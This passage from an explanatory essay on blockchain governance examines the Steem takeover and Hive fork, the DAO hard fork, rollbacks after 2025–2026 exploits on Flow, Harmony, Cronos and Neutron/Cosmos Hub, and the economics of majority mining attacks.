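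Li and colleagues then simulated other voting rules with the same voters and found that Steem would have been hardest to capture if each holder could vote for only one candidate. This result depends on their assumption that voters who lost some of their votes would drop their newest choices first. They also counted how many of the largest voters would have to join forces to take over each network. The number fell to one on Steem in the month of Sun's takeover, and it had already fallen to one on TRON, Sun's own network, in October 2019.

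EOSIO faced a similar dispute in December 2021, when its founding company, Block.one, planned to transfer its early-mined coins to another company. The block producers stopped Block.one from controlling the coins, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute this outcome to EOSIO's stronger resistance to takeovers. The disputed coins were also only about 6% of the supply, compared with 20% on Steem, and no exchange used its customers' votes to intervene.

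### Eighteen days of resistance

Steem's users first tried to win the network back by voting. On the day of the takeover, a well-known member posted on Steemit, asking readers either to make the member their proxy or to vote for the 21 community candidates then ranked 22 to 42, and to use all 30 of their votes. This strategy exploited the voting rule in the same way Sun had.

In response, users made nearly 40,000 changes to their votes and proxies within a day, about a hundred times the usual number. By the second day, those who followed the call had more than ten times the voting power of those who resisted independently. Ten days after the takeover, every candidate the call recommended had gained votes and ranked in the top 25.

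*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* measures how far resistance to the takeover restored the balance of power. It credits each block to the voters who elected its producer, in proportion to their stakes, and counts the fewest voters who together account for half of all blocks. The takeover cut this number from 49 to 2, and the resistance brought it back to about 14. But the resisters would have needed approval from 17 block producers to freeze Sun's coins again, and Sun could put a fifth of the supply behind each of his candidates. The former producers decided to leave instead.

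Steem users started Hive on 20 March by copying Steem's records up to block 41,818,752. Someone with 1,000 STEEM then also had 1,000 HIVE, the new network's coin, and could log in to both networks under the same name. The copy left out the founding company's coins. *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hive also delayed the effect of newly acquired voting power to give users time to respond to another attack. Such a delay on Steem would have prevented Sun from completing the takeover in 44 minutes.

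### Confiscation on both chains

Producers on both networks took coins from their opponents. According to Ba and colleagues, Hive's producers froze or confiscated all the funds of those behind the takeover. On 20 May 2020, Steem's new producers used a hard fork of their own to move 23.6 million STEEM out of their opponents' accounts without the owners' signatures.

Steem's producers did not keep the coins they seized. The fork sent the coins to a new account, but whoever held its key passed them on to Bittrex, an American exchange, with a message that described them as stolen and asked Bittrex to return them to their owners. The owners still did not have their coins and now depended on a company to give them back.

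Sun got no copy of his coins on Hive, the network his opponents were building, but he kept the originals on Steem. Steem's May fork took the original coins from people who had bought or earned them, although they still had their HIVE. Steemit had called it criminal when producers froze a few accounts in February. In May, the producers who replaced them went further and took the coins.

The 13-week unlocking period made the owners more vulnerable. Someone who began withdrawing on the day Hive started would have received eight of the 13 installments by 20 May, with more than a third of the coins still locked. HIVE was also hard to sell at first. CriptoNoticias reported that only two trading platforms had listed it just after the fork.

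### How many users moved?

Because the fork copied every account under the same name, researchers could follow users from one network to the other. Ba and colleagues sorted the accounts that existed before the fork by what they did up to January 2021. They counted anyone who did at least one thing on Hive as having moved, even if that person kept using Steem. They also separated social activity, such as posts, votes and comments, from financial activity, such as transfers of coins. *Analyzing and predicting user cross-chain behavior with temporal multilayer graphs* (Ba, 2023) gives the number of actions, or operations, recorded on each network over the same period.

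| Activity from the fork to January 2021 | Steem | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier accounts, social activity | 43,339 (Steem only) | 21,454 (Hive or both) |
| Earlier accounts, financial activity | 12,757 (Steem only) | 16,295 (Hive or both) |
| Social operations | 78.8 million | 206.2 million |
| Financial operations | 10.3 million | 4.0 million |

Only a third of the socially active accounts moved, but Hive had 72% of the social operations. The most plausible explanation is that the busiest users left and many occasional ones stayed, although new accounts and automated voting could also have affected the totals. By contrast, more than half of the accounts that handled money used Hive, but 72% of the financial operations took place on Steem. These counts don't measure the sums involved, since a transfer of one coin counts the same as a transfer of a million.

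About 95% of the earlier accounts did nothing social on either network after the fork. Many had probably been inactive for years, so it would be wrong to count them as losses. Steem's total of more than a million registered accounts is therefore a misleading measure of its community.

The most prominent users tended to leave. *User migration across Web3 online social networks*, by Galdeman, Zignani and Gaito, examined small groups of central accounts, including those with the most incoming social connections and those that had served most often as producers, and found that most of these accounts moved. Among 21 long-serving producers who were also socially active, 11 ended up on Hive, and 7 of them first spent several months on both networks. They could do this because Hive kept everyone's Steem username, so they didn't have to decide on the first day whether Hive would survive.

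People directly connected to the central accounts were also more likely to move than other active users. Galdeman and colleagues interpret this as influence, but users may also have followed accounts whose opinions they already shared. Ba and colleagues found that groups on the edge of the network left more often than groups near its center. Groups whose members traded coins with many others in the group tended to stay. This fits the theory that people hesitate to leave a network until others do, because a person who leaves such a group before the others loses trading partners.

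Almost all the leading producers moved together. Of Hive's 27 leading producers, 25 continued to make blocks after the takeover, and 17 of them made as many as before. On Steem, the former leaders all lost their seats within two months, and only one of the 20 people who replaced them had ever produced a block there. Steem kept running under its new producers but missed about 360 more blocks a day than Hive, out of an expected 28,800.

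### Did Sun win?

Sun kept the original network with its name, the Steemit website and the founding company's coins. His opponents had to build a new reputation and persuade exchanges to accept a new coin. Steemit had said it would hand control back to the community after four to six weeks, once it had restored order, but its main account kept voting for about five months. By then, newcomers held all 20 elected seats.

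On the other hand, Sun had bought Steem for its users, and the most active of them left. The earlier illustration of a captor's losses shows how much their departure might matter. If 72% of a system's value leaves before the captor can profit, the planned gain has to be about 2.6 times the price of control to make the capture worthwhile. If only 28% leaves, it has to be about 0.4 times the price. The social figures suggest the first case and the financial figures the second, but neither set measures value, so they don't show whether Sun made a profit.

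Profit may also be the wrong way to judge the takeover. The post on DSHR's Blog argues that it brought TRON no immediate financial reward, but that long-term control of the blockchain was worth far more than the cost of staking the coins. This would explain why the threat of a fork did not deter Sun's side. Steemit complained about that threat in a blog post, so they knew about it and went ahead anyway.

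The experience doesn't seem to have deterred Sun from contested votes either. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, he presumably borrowed a large amount of MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, in early 2022 to influence a decision there. He returned the tokens without voting after others noticed. A few days later, a similar attempt with borrowed tokens failed at Compound.

For the people who left, the fork worked better as a rescue than as a deterrent. They kept their records, their names and much of their community, including nearly all of the experienced block producers. They did not regain control of Steem, and some had their remaining coins there seized. Power was more concentrated on Hive than it had been on Steem before the takeover. Immediately after the fork, 29 voters accounted for half of Hive's blocks, compared with 49 on Steem before the takeover and 5 on Steem under Sun. A year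 later, power was still clearly less concentrated on Hive than on Sun's Steem.

For Sun's opponents, the fork was clearly an improvement. In March 2020 they could no longer choose Steem as it was before he arrived. They could choose between Steem, where 5 voters now accounted for half of the blocks, and Hive, where 29 did. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* concludes that perhaps nobody won in terms of decentralization, which is fair as a comparison with Steem before Sun.

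### What made leaving possible

Steem's users didn't have to argue for long about whether a capture had taken place or who was behind it, because Sun had announced his purchase, the company's accounts were public, and anybody could see the exchanges' votes on the blockchain. The takeover also replaced every elected producer within an hour, which gave users a common reason to act. A takeover that replaced one producer a month might never have provoked 40,000 votes in a day.

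The disputed coins were also easy to separate from everyone else's because they sat in a few known accounts. Hive's developers could leave them out of the copy and give other holders their full balances. This would have been much harder if Sun had bought the same number of coins anonymously through thousands of accounts. The coins held by exchanges were more difficult to deal with. The exchanges had used them to help Sun without asking the customers who owned them, so Hive could not cancel those coins without punishing the customers.

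Almost everything users valued was on the blockchain itself, so a fork could copy their posts, followers and coins, which it could not do with the ether in a DAO's treasury. Developers of outside applications could also take their work elsewhere. SteemWallet's team withdrew its app in protest, and another service, Steem Engine, took down its website.

Steem's former block producers were ready to make blocks on Hive, the copied chain, from the first day. They already had the servers, the technical knowledge and the users' trust, and the campaign to win back Steem had given them an organized group of supporters. Ordinary users only had to log in with their existing usernames.

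Exchanges ultimately determined whether the new coins were worth anything outside Hive. Two trading platforms were enough to establish a price. Customers who kept their STEEM on an exchange could not claim their HIVE directly, because the exchange held the keys. It received the new coins and decided whether to pass them on. Some of these exchanges had just used the same customers' deposits to help Sun.

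## When can a community reverse what an attacker has done?

Steem's users left and let Sun keep the original network. A community can also stay and undo the damage, either by moving particular coins back to their owners or by discarding every block since the attack. This works only while the stolen coins are still on the network, so the people who run the network have to agree before the coins leave. Ethereum had about a month to decide how to respond to the 2016 attack on The DAO, but in the attacks of 2025 and 2026, some of the money was out of reach within hours.

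### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a program on Ethereum. Members bought its tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share of the ether into a child DAO, a new fund with the same rules.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker used this exit to steal ether. When a member split off, the program paid out first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. The attacker wrote a contract that requested another payment each time it was paid, before the balance changed. The program therefore paid the same claim repeatedly, until the attacker's child DAO held over 3.6 million ether, worth 40 to 50 million dollars at the time.

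The attacker couldn't spend the ether yet because it was in a child DAO, which had to stay open to new members for 27 days before paying anything out. A payout then needed a proposal and a further wait. Everyone could see where the coins were and knew roughly how long they would stay there.

Fortune (2016) describes a group of friendly hackers, called Robin Hood, who tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded. Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell, warned in IBTimes' *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship* that such a contest could go on for months, with each side splitting The DAO into smaller and smaller pieces until none was worth attacking.

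### A freeze that miners could not enforce

Most of the community first favored a soft fork, in which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would freeze the stolen coins for as long as a majority followed the rule, but returning them to their owners would still require a hard fork. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd pointed out that two or three people controlled enough of Ethereum's mining to impose the freeze. He had heard that miners had already imposed it, but they never activated the soft fork.

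Paul Sztorc, a Bitcoin researcher, expected miners to break the freeze if the attacker offered them a million ether. Buterin thought this unlikely. A mining pool that broke the freeze would lose money unless the others did the same, so the miners faced the same problem as users who want to leave a system someone has captured.

The plan failed because Sirer and two students, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, found a flaw in it. A miner usually can't tell what an Ethereum program will do without running it. Anyone could therefore send miners a program that performed a long calculation and touched The DAO only in its last step. Miners who enforced the freeze would run the whole calculation, then discard the transaction and collect no fee. The sender would pay almost nothing, and enough of these transactions would stop the network from processing anything else. Within hours of the warning, miners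 began to drop their support, and the developers then withdrew the software.

Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* presents the flaw as a protection against captors, but the protection is narrower than the title claims. Any majority that blocks transactions based on what they do is open to the same attack. However, the post concedes that miners can still easily reject transactions by source address, which is all a captor needs to silence a known opponent. The flaw does make it harder to freeze a contract that anyone can use, though this hinders rescuers as much as captors.

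### The hard fork

The remaining choices were a hard fork or doing nothing. Under the hard fork, new software would move the ether into a contract where The DAO's members could exchange every 100 tokens for about one ether. Fortune puts the amount at about 12 million ether and describes all of it as coming from the hackers' accounts, but the attacker had taken less than a third of that. The rest had stayed in The DAO or was ether that the friendly hackers had rescued.

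People voted informally from their addresses, and each address counted in proportion to the ether it held. Owners of only about 5% of all ether took part, and those holding more than 85% of that ether supported the fork. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft.

Most miners and users adopted the new software. Those who refused kept running a chain called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still owned the stolen coins. These coins traded at a much lower price than ether, so the reversal deprived the attacker of most of the stolen value.

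### Who had the right to decide?

Todd thought the fork was a bad idea, but his essay is mostly about who should decide. He argued that developers who release official software with a refund built in have in effect made the decision themselves, because the official version is so persuasive in a crisis. Many of Ethereum's core developers also had money at stake. He also argued that once people know developers can arrange to freeze coins, governments will ask them to. He wondered what Buterin would say to an FBI agent who wanted help after an exchange was hacked, or to a Russian official who wanted to freeze an American exchange's funds.

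Todd proposed a vote in which each coin counts once and the software itself carries out the result. He thought an advisory poll would not be enough, since somebody could rig it, and people would look to Buterin to decide if the result was unclear. He conceded that a coin vote would give no say to people who had invested time rather than money, and that whoever designed the vote would still be exercising authority.

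Buterin told IBTimes that the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network, had taken no position, and that developers were writing the software so that the community could choose. He considered hard forks more democratic than soft forks because a few miners can impose a soft fork, while a hard fork needs the whole community to take part. Sirer added that the developers had followed public opinion rather than led it, and he thought undoing a mistake so early in the network's life would set no precedent.

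Alex Van de Sande, the Foundation's lead designer, had opposed the fork because he believed forks like it should be technically impossible. The debate convinced him that they would always be possible, whether or not Ethereum carried out this one. He worried about a world in which a wealthy minority or an angry majority could take a group's property.

The survival of Ethereum Classic supports Buterin's position, since people who rejected the refund could keep the ledger they preferred. It doesn't refute Todd's point about official software, because people could accept the refund through a routine upgrade, while those who refused had to keep a separate network running.

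Todd's remedy has a more serious weakness. A binding coin vote can decide what to do about a thief who holds few votes, but an attacker who has captured governance by holding most of the coins would win it. Sun won such a vote on Steem in 44 minutes.

### Why the lock mattered more than the vote

Developers could have released the fork without any vote, and miners could have adopted it. Without the lock, the attacker could have sent the ether to an exchange on the day of the theft, sold it and withdrawn the money. A fork that returned the ether to The DAO's members would then have taken it from innocent buyers and left the attacker with the proceeds.

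The lock also kept the stolen coins apart from everyone else's, so the fork could change the balances of a few known contracts and leave all other transactions alone. Someone who had received wages in ether during those 33 days still had them. The community spent much of the first two weeks on a soft fork that didn't work, but because of the lock, the coins were still there when it had to start again.

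### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Sirer's prediction that the refund would set no precedent looks doubtful ten years later, at least for smaller networks. Several have planned or carried out reversals within days of an attack, although they might have done so without Ethereum's example. The table compares four cases. None of these networks had a lock like The DAO's to stop the attacker from moving the coins.

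| Network | Time to act | Who decided | What they undid | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, December 2025 | Rollback proposed within hours of the halt, dropped two days after the attack | Developers and validators, under pressure from bridge operators | Forged tokens only | $3.9 million |
| Harmony, August 2026 | Rollback proposed after six days | The Harmony team and validators | Every transaction since the attack, including 109,126 ordinary ones | No verified figure; one estimate is $3.2 million |
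| Cronos, August 2026 | Chain halted after almost two hours, restarted after about 11 | The Cronos team and validators | Every transaction in 10,961 blocks | $9.19 million |
| Neutron and Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Neutron paused shortly after the attack, then Cosmos Hub for about 25 hours | Cosmos Hub's validators | The attacker's remaining coins on Cosmos Hub | $1.8 million |

The exchange Crypto.com launched the Cronos blockchain in 2021 and remains closely linked to it. On 30 August 2026, an attacker drove up the price of TONIC, a thinly traded token, and used it as collateral to borrow from the lending service Tectonic. According to Cronos's 7 September account, summarized in The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), the attacker borrowed $120.4 million from nine markets, and rolling back the chain reversed $111.2 million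 of this. The other $9.19 million had already left the network. Two news reports put the damage well below Cronos's figure, at $74 million (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*) and just over $75 million (White, *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*).

The Cronos team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes, but the chain kept running for more than an hour after that before validators stopped it. If the money left at a steady rate, halting at 36 minutes would have cut the loss to about $3 million. The validators then went back to the last block before the attack, which erased 1 hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions.

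Cronos defended this as a hard decision, saying that restarting without it would have left the borrowed assets in the attacker's control. It did not discuss Ethereum's method of changing only selected balances. That method gets harder once an attacker has traded with other people, but it would have spared users who had nothing to do with Tectonic. White reports that some critics objected to stopping a whole network because of a flaw in one application.

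Harmony had a worse problem, because the flaw was in the network itself. Harmony divides its work among parallel chains called shards. When someone moves coins from one shard to another, the first shard issues a receipt and the second credits the coins. On 11 August 2026, an attacker began forging these receipts. Verichains, a security firm, counts about 3.01 trillion forged coins, roughly 200 times the real supply of ONE, Harmony's currency. According to Rekt's *Harmony*, one wallet sent 2.385 trillion of them in transfers over 106 seconds. An outsider raised the alarm before Harmony announced anything. Harmony's own supply counter left out the forged coins, so it showed nothing unusual.

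Harmony eventually traced nearly all of the forged coins. But The Block's *Harmony plans pre-attack rollback after exploiter forged 3 trillion ONE tokens* (2026) reports that Harmony couldn't safely destroy many of them, probably because they had reached exchanges and other services where they mixed with genuine coins. Harmony therefore proposed to discard every transaction made since the attack began. *Harmony Proposes Rollback To Resolve Hack That Forged Trillions of Tokens* (Castro, 2026) reports that Harmony classed 96% of these transactions as automated, most of them by trading bots. But people made more than 4,000 of the transactions themselves, and the bots' trades also involved people's money.

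The rollback went ahead, but in early September Harmony decided to close its chain and move its token, ONE, to Ethereum because it considered the threat from "state actors and AI agents" too great. *Harmony shuts down over AI fears* (Harrison, 2026) reports that ONE had lost more than 40% of its value in a month. Harmony had also lost $100 million to theft in 2022, and its applications now held only about $150,000, down from over $1 billion at their peak, so the August attack was at most one cause among several. The move copied only the balances in ordinary wallets, and people who had deposited tokens in contracts had three days to withdraw them.

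The Flow blockchain announced a rollback after an attack but did not carry it out. On 27 December 2025, an attacker forged tokens on Flow and sent about $3.9 million off the network before validators halted it. Cryptonewz's *Flow Blockchain Plans Controversial Rollback to Undo $3.9M Hack* reports that within hours, developers proposed restoring the network to its state before the attack. Companies that move coins between Flow and other networks objected. One of them, deBridge, said publicly that it had received no notice and that a rollback could harm innocent users while leaving the attacker unaffected. deBridge and LayerZero, another of these companies, recommended a hard fork that would repair the flaw and block only the illicit funds.

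*Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* (2025) reports that Flow gave up the plan two days later and restarted from the last confirmed block before the halt. It kept legitimate transactions, began destroying the forged tokens and temporarily restricted the accounts connected with them. The objectors were right that a rollback couldn't have recovered the $3.9 million. The price of Flow's token fell from 17 cents to a low of about 8 before settling near 10. Catenaa, a news site, attributes the fall to the rollback announcement, but traders were learning about the attack at the same time.

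### Why a bridge puts coins out of reach

The companies that objected at Flow run bridges, services that let people use coins from one network on another. A typical bridge locks a coin on the first network and issues a claim to it on the second. Whoever holds the claim can return it to unlock the coin. Neither network can change the other's records.

In the ledger of Ana, Ben and Carla, Ben has already moved his 20 coins through such a bridge to another network, so the bridge holds 20 locked coins and Ben holds 20 claims. Carla steals Ana's 10 coins, sends them through the bridge and sells the 10 new claims to a stranger named Dora. The community then rolls the first network back to the block before the theft.

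| Stage | Ana's coins | Coins locked in the bridge | Claims on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| After Carla uses the bridge | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| After the rollback | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Ana has her coins back, but 20 coins now have to cover 30 claims. If the holders share the loss in proportion to their claims, Ben gets about 13 coins for his 20 claims and Dora gets about 7 for her 10. If the bridge pays claims in the order they arrive, Ben and Dora will race to withdraw. Carla has already been paid and loses nothing. Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery* lists doubled balances of this kind among the reasons bridge operators and legal advisers gave for opposing Flow's rollback.

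The other network could also cancel the 10 claims, but Dora would lose them, and the network's members would have to rewrite their own record to repair a theft that happened somewhere else. They would have to do it before Dora sold the claims or moved them to a third network. Exchanges pose the same problem because they keep their own records of who has deposited what. More than a week after its rollback, Cronos was still working with exchanges and bridges to make their accounts match.

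A shortfall in a bridge can go unnoticed for a long time. In June 2026, an attacker created 40 false bitcoin claims, worth $3.6 million, through the Nomic bridge. The false claims left a bitcoin token on the exchange Osmosis 36% unbacked, and Osmosis took 74 days to find out. By then, a rollback would have erased more than two months of everyone's transactions.

Thieves can also use what they stole to obtain other assets. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) describes a theft from Kelp, a service that issues a token representing staked ether. The attackers compromised the system that checks messages between networks and obtained about 18% of these tokens. They pledged the tokens as collateral at several lending services and borrowed about $236 million in genuine ether. Cancelling the stolen tokens at that point would have left the lenders with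 worthless collateral.

An attacker may want a rollback. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University describes research on Arbitrum, a network that collects transactions into batches for Ethereum to record. Some bridges pay out as soon as Arbitrum has provisionally accepted a deposit. An attacker could make a deposit, collect the money on another network and then cause the deposit's batch to fail. One method was to fill the batch with data that exceeded the size limit when unpacked. A bug caused the computers unpacking it to roll back the transactions. This would return the deposit, leaving the attacker with the money on both networks. Someone who expects a community to vote for a rollback could do the same without a bug, by sending coins through a bridge while the community is discussing the rollback.

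### How $20,200 bought control over $9.5 million

Neutron is a blockchain in the Cosmos family, a group of networks that can easily pass coins to one another. In June 2026, its developers put it into long-term maintenance. Its token, NTRN, had become cheap, but holders could still vote on changes to applications that held other people's money.

In September, somebody submitted a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover" on a fast schedule. The attacker spent $20,199 on voting power and staked it 12 minutes before voting closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). Other holders had almost no time to notice, let alone buy tokens and vote against the proposal.

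The proposal passed and gave the attacker control of the exchange Astroport and the staking service Drop. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that the attacker drained assets worth $4.9 million from one and $4.4 million from the other. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, puts the total in their contracts at $9.5 million, about 470 times what the votes cost. In the large DAOs that Falk and colleagues studied, changing a vote would usually have cost thousands of times more than this attacker paid.

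The attacker then tried to move the money away. Neutron paused shortly after the attack, trapping about $5 million, but another $2.2 million had already reached Cosmos Hub, the family's central network, as ATOM, the Hub's coin. On 22 September, the Hub's validators stopped their own chain for 24 hours and 48 minutes, although it had worked as intended.

During the halt, the validators moved the attacker's ATOM to a wallet jointly controlled by several companies that run validators. They did this without the key holder's signature. Whale Alert gives the amount as 1.23 million ATOM and White as about 1.73 million. The lower figure is closer to the 1.2 million that Toon reports in the attacker's address before the restart. The attacker kept $1.8 million that had already crossed a bridge to Ethereum.

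Recovering or trapping four-fifths of the money helped the victims, but it would not discourage another attacker. The $1.8 million that escaped was about 90 times what the votes had cost. To make the attack unprofitable, the validators would have had to stop more than 99.7% of the money from leaving. The threat of users abandoning Neutron would have mattered even less, since the attacker could lose no more than $20,199 on the tokens. Users couldn't have rescued the deposits by copying the chain, because many of the assets came from other networks.

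The validators could respond because the attacker had captured the token vote but not block production. On Steem, the votes that approved Sun's candidates also put them in charge of producing blocks, so his opponents had no one who could stop the chain. A longer voting period or a delay before the decision took effect would also have helped on Neutron, and a network can adopt both rules in advance.

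### When the coins are spread over several networks

Thieves can make a reversal even harder by spreading the coins over several networks. The Flow attacker had a wallet on Ethereum and, as Cryptonewz reports, tried to launder money through Thorchain and Chainflip, two services that exchange coins between networks. Investigators could trace the coins, but Flow's validators could change only Flow's record.

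Every community involved would have to act almost at once to reverse such a theft completely. If one refused, or took as long as Cronos did to halt its chain, the thieves could send more of the money to that chain. Each community would also have to cancel its own members' payments to make up for a failure elsewhere.

When a community can't reverse a theft, it may still be able to bargain. On 6 September 2026, somebody withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid, a smaller network linked to Bitcoin. Its operators stopped the network, disabled its bridge to Bitcoin and asked exchanges to suspend deposits. The people who took the coins called themselves friendly hackers. After negotiating, they returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept the rest, worth about $48 million, probably as a reward. The halt made the coins harder to sell, which may have encouraged a settlement, but the outcome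 also depended on the hackers being willing to return most of the money.

### Fast reversals need few deciders

Cronos could act within two hours because it has relatively few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum could not do the same. Their participants are more numerous and more independent, and persuading enough of them to abandon two hours of payments would take far longer than an attacker needs to use a bridge. By the time they agreed, a rollback would also cancel days or weeks of other people's transactions. (Miners can replace recent blocks without anyone's permission if they have enough computing power, but that is usually an attack rather than a remedy.)

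The people who can act quickly to help an attack's victims can use the same power against them. Cosmos Hub's validators took coins from a thief in September 2026, and Steem's producers took coins from Sun's opponents in May 2020, both without the owner's signature. The validators had a much better reason, but the software does not check the reason. Someone who gains control of a small group of validators therefore gets a way to confiscate coins that the group has already practiced and users have already accepted.

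If one company controls enough validators to reverse an attack on its customers, it can also capture the network, so the other users depend on its good behavior. They may reasonably accept this for small payments, but the risk is greater if they keep their savings on the network, because the company's interests can change or a government can order it to use its control.

One way to reduce this danger is to make stopping a chain easier than changing its record. Cosmos Hub already works somewhat like this. Validators with more than two-thirds of the staked coins must approve each new block, so validators with just over a third can halt the chain by switching off, while restarting it with altered balances requires more than two-thirds. A quick halt can hold the coins in place while a wider group decides what to do with them, as the waiting period did for The DAO.

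But a halt freezes everyone else's coins too. For more than a day, people on Cosmos Hub could not sell their coins through the chain, pay anyone or withdraw to another network. A captor with a third of the stake could also halt the chain to trap users who were trying to leave. A delay on only large or unusual withdrawals would trap fewer users, though someone would have to decide beforehand which withdrawals count as unusual.

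## Can a fork stop an attacker with most of the mining power?

Cosmos Hub's validators could stop an attack because nobody can add a block to that network without them. A proof-of-work network has no such fixed group. Anyone with machines can mine, and whoever has most of the computing power can replace recent blocks without anyone's approval. A fork can leave a captor's coins out of the new ledger, as Hive did with Sun's, but it can't exclude mining machines, which work equally well on both branches.

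### How a majority attack works

An attacker with most of the computing power can take back a deposit at an exchange by publishing a longer branch that omits it. The attacker builds this branch in secret while the exchange waits to credit the deposit, and in it sends the same coins to another address the attacker controls.

In *Trust at Scale* (2024), the economist Eric Budish calculates how long this attack takes on a network that adds a block every ten minutes. He assumes that the attacker spreads the payments over an hour and that recipients wait another hour. An attacker with 51% of the computing power then needs more than nine hours on average, because the secret branch grows only slightly faster than the public one. With 59%, the attack takes about two hours and twenty minutes.

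An attacker with most of the mining power can censor someone openly by refusing to build on any block that contains a payment from that person. The attacker's own branch soon overtakes any such block, and the miner who produced it loses the reward. Other miners therefore have a reason to leave the person's payments out as well.

### The same machines on both branches

The community can agree to ignore the attacker's branch and continue from the one that contains the exchange's deposit. This returns the money, but the attacker can repeat the attack the next day. Moving to a new network doesn't help either. If the attacker has 60 machines and everyone else has 40, and half of the others move to a fork, the attacker can point 30 machines at each branch and have 60% of the mining power on each.

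Budish also objects that such a rescue depends on a particular group of people deciding which branch is real, which Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary. He imagines a bank such as Goldman Sachs claiming billions of dollars in bitcoin that the longest branch assigns to somebody else. The bank would have to rely on "the Bitcoin community" to take its side.

### What security has to cost

Budish's main argument concerns how much a network must pay its miners to make an attack unprofitable. Because anyone may mine, people keep adding machines until the total cost of mining a block roughly equals the payment for it, *P*. An attacker has to outspend these miners for as long as the attack lasts. If the attack costs as much as the honest miners spend on *k* blocks, its total cost is *kP*. An attacker who could gain *V* is deterred only if *kP* is larger than *V*, so the network must pay

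*P* > *V* / *k*

for every block, whether or not anybody is attacking.

In the two-hour example, the cheapest attack uses 59% of the computing power and *k* is 20. Suppose a small network pays its miners 1,000 dollars a block. An attack would cost about 20,000 dollars, so double-spending a million would be very profitable. To prevent it, the network would have to pay more than 50,000 dollars a block. At 144 blocks a day, the network would pay miners more than 7.2 million dollars daily, over seven times the sum at risk.

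The required payment grows in proportion to what an attacker could steal. A bank, by contrast, can protect more money without hiring proportionally more guards, because robbers also fear the police and the courts, whose cost is shared by many banks. Buterin made a similar complaint about proof of work in a 2016 post that Budish quotes, writing that attack and defense cost the same, so the defender has no advantage.

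An attack may cost even less, since the attacker collects the rewards for the blocks in the winning branch. In the example, these rewards would be worth about 20,000 dollars, which would cancel the whole cost. This works only if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the puzzle doesn't get harder during the attack and the coin keeps its price. Budish thinks an attacker would realistically face some extra costs, but the rewards could still pay for much of an attack.

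### Machines that are useless elsewhere

An attack costs more if the attacker has to buy machines that become worthless afterwards. Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips that can do almost nothing except solve Bitcoin's puzzle. An attacker who rents ordinary computers pays for a few hours of use, but one who buys ASICs could lose the chips' entire value if the attack destroys confidence in the coin.

Budish estimates this effect for Bitcoin. He assumes that machines account for 40% of the cost of mining and that owning them costs 50% of their price each year in depreciation and interest. The payment the network needs then falls from 5% of what an attacker could gain to 0.002%.

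| What an attacker could gain | Payment per block if machines keep their value | Payment per block if the attack makes them worthless |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $20 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $20,000 |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $2 million |

Bitcoin has paid miners about $250,000 a block in recent years. That payment would deter only attacks worth less than $5 million according to the middle column, but attacks worth up to about $12.5 billion according to the last column. The higher figure helps explain why nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin.

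The coin's price doesn't have to fall to zero for this to work. Miners must pay for electricity whatever the coin is worth, so a fall in price reduces what they earn on their machines. In Budish's model, a permanent 20% fall halves the value of the machines, and a permanent 40% fall makes them worthless. But a fall like that also hurts everyone who owns the coin and rewards an attacker who has sold it short.

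A community can deliberately impose the same loss by forking. If it changes the mining puzzle, ASICs built for the old one stop working on the new branch. The attacker's chips become useless if users and exchanges follow the fork. The threat of such a change should restrain an attacker who has invested in ASICs.

Carrying out the threat is expensive, because honest miners lose their machines too. It also works only once, because until manufacturers build chips for the new puzzle, people mine with general-purpose hardware, which an attacker can rent and return. The network moves from the last column of the table to the middle one, where it needs far larger payments to be safe. Buterin wrote in his 2016 post that after the first change of algorithm, the attacker "can attack again and again".

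A small group of Bitcoin users changed the mining puzzle in 2026, although their opponents were ordinary miners rather than thieves. The group supported BIP 110, a temporary limit on the data people can put in blocks. When its rules took effect on 8 August, nearly all miners ignored them, and the network split. The developer Luke Dashjr writes in *Draft BIP* that the group's branch kept about 0.15% of the computing power. Bitcoin adjusts the puzzle's difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, so the branch would have needed about 25 years to reach the next adjustment.

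Dashjr also feared that the other miners could return with their ASICs and overwhelm the branch whenever they liked. The group therefore switched to another puzzle, BLAKE2b, and made the first block under it about four million times easier to find. Dashjr's account is partisan, treating this tiny branch as the real Bitcoin and calling the other one "Spamcoin". Still, the change dealt with a real problem, since a branch with so little computing power could hardly function under the old puzzle. But making blocks so easy to find also made them easy for an attacker to replace.

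### Repeated attacks on Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Gold

Smaller networks have suffered several majority attacks. Six of the attacks Budish lists were on Ethereum Classic, the chain whose supporters refused to refund The DAO's victims, or Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin. He compiled the figures from news reports and statements by exchanges and developers, and warns that the details are limited.

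| Network | Date | Most blocks replaced at once | Approximate time covered | Reported theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | 16 May 2018 | 22 | 4 hours | $18.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 5 January 2019 | 140 | 30 minutes | $1.1 million |
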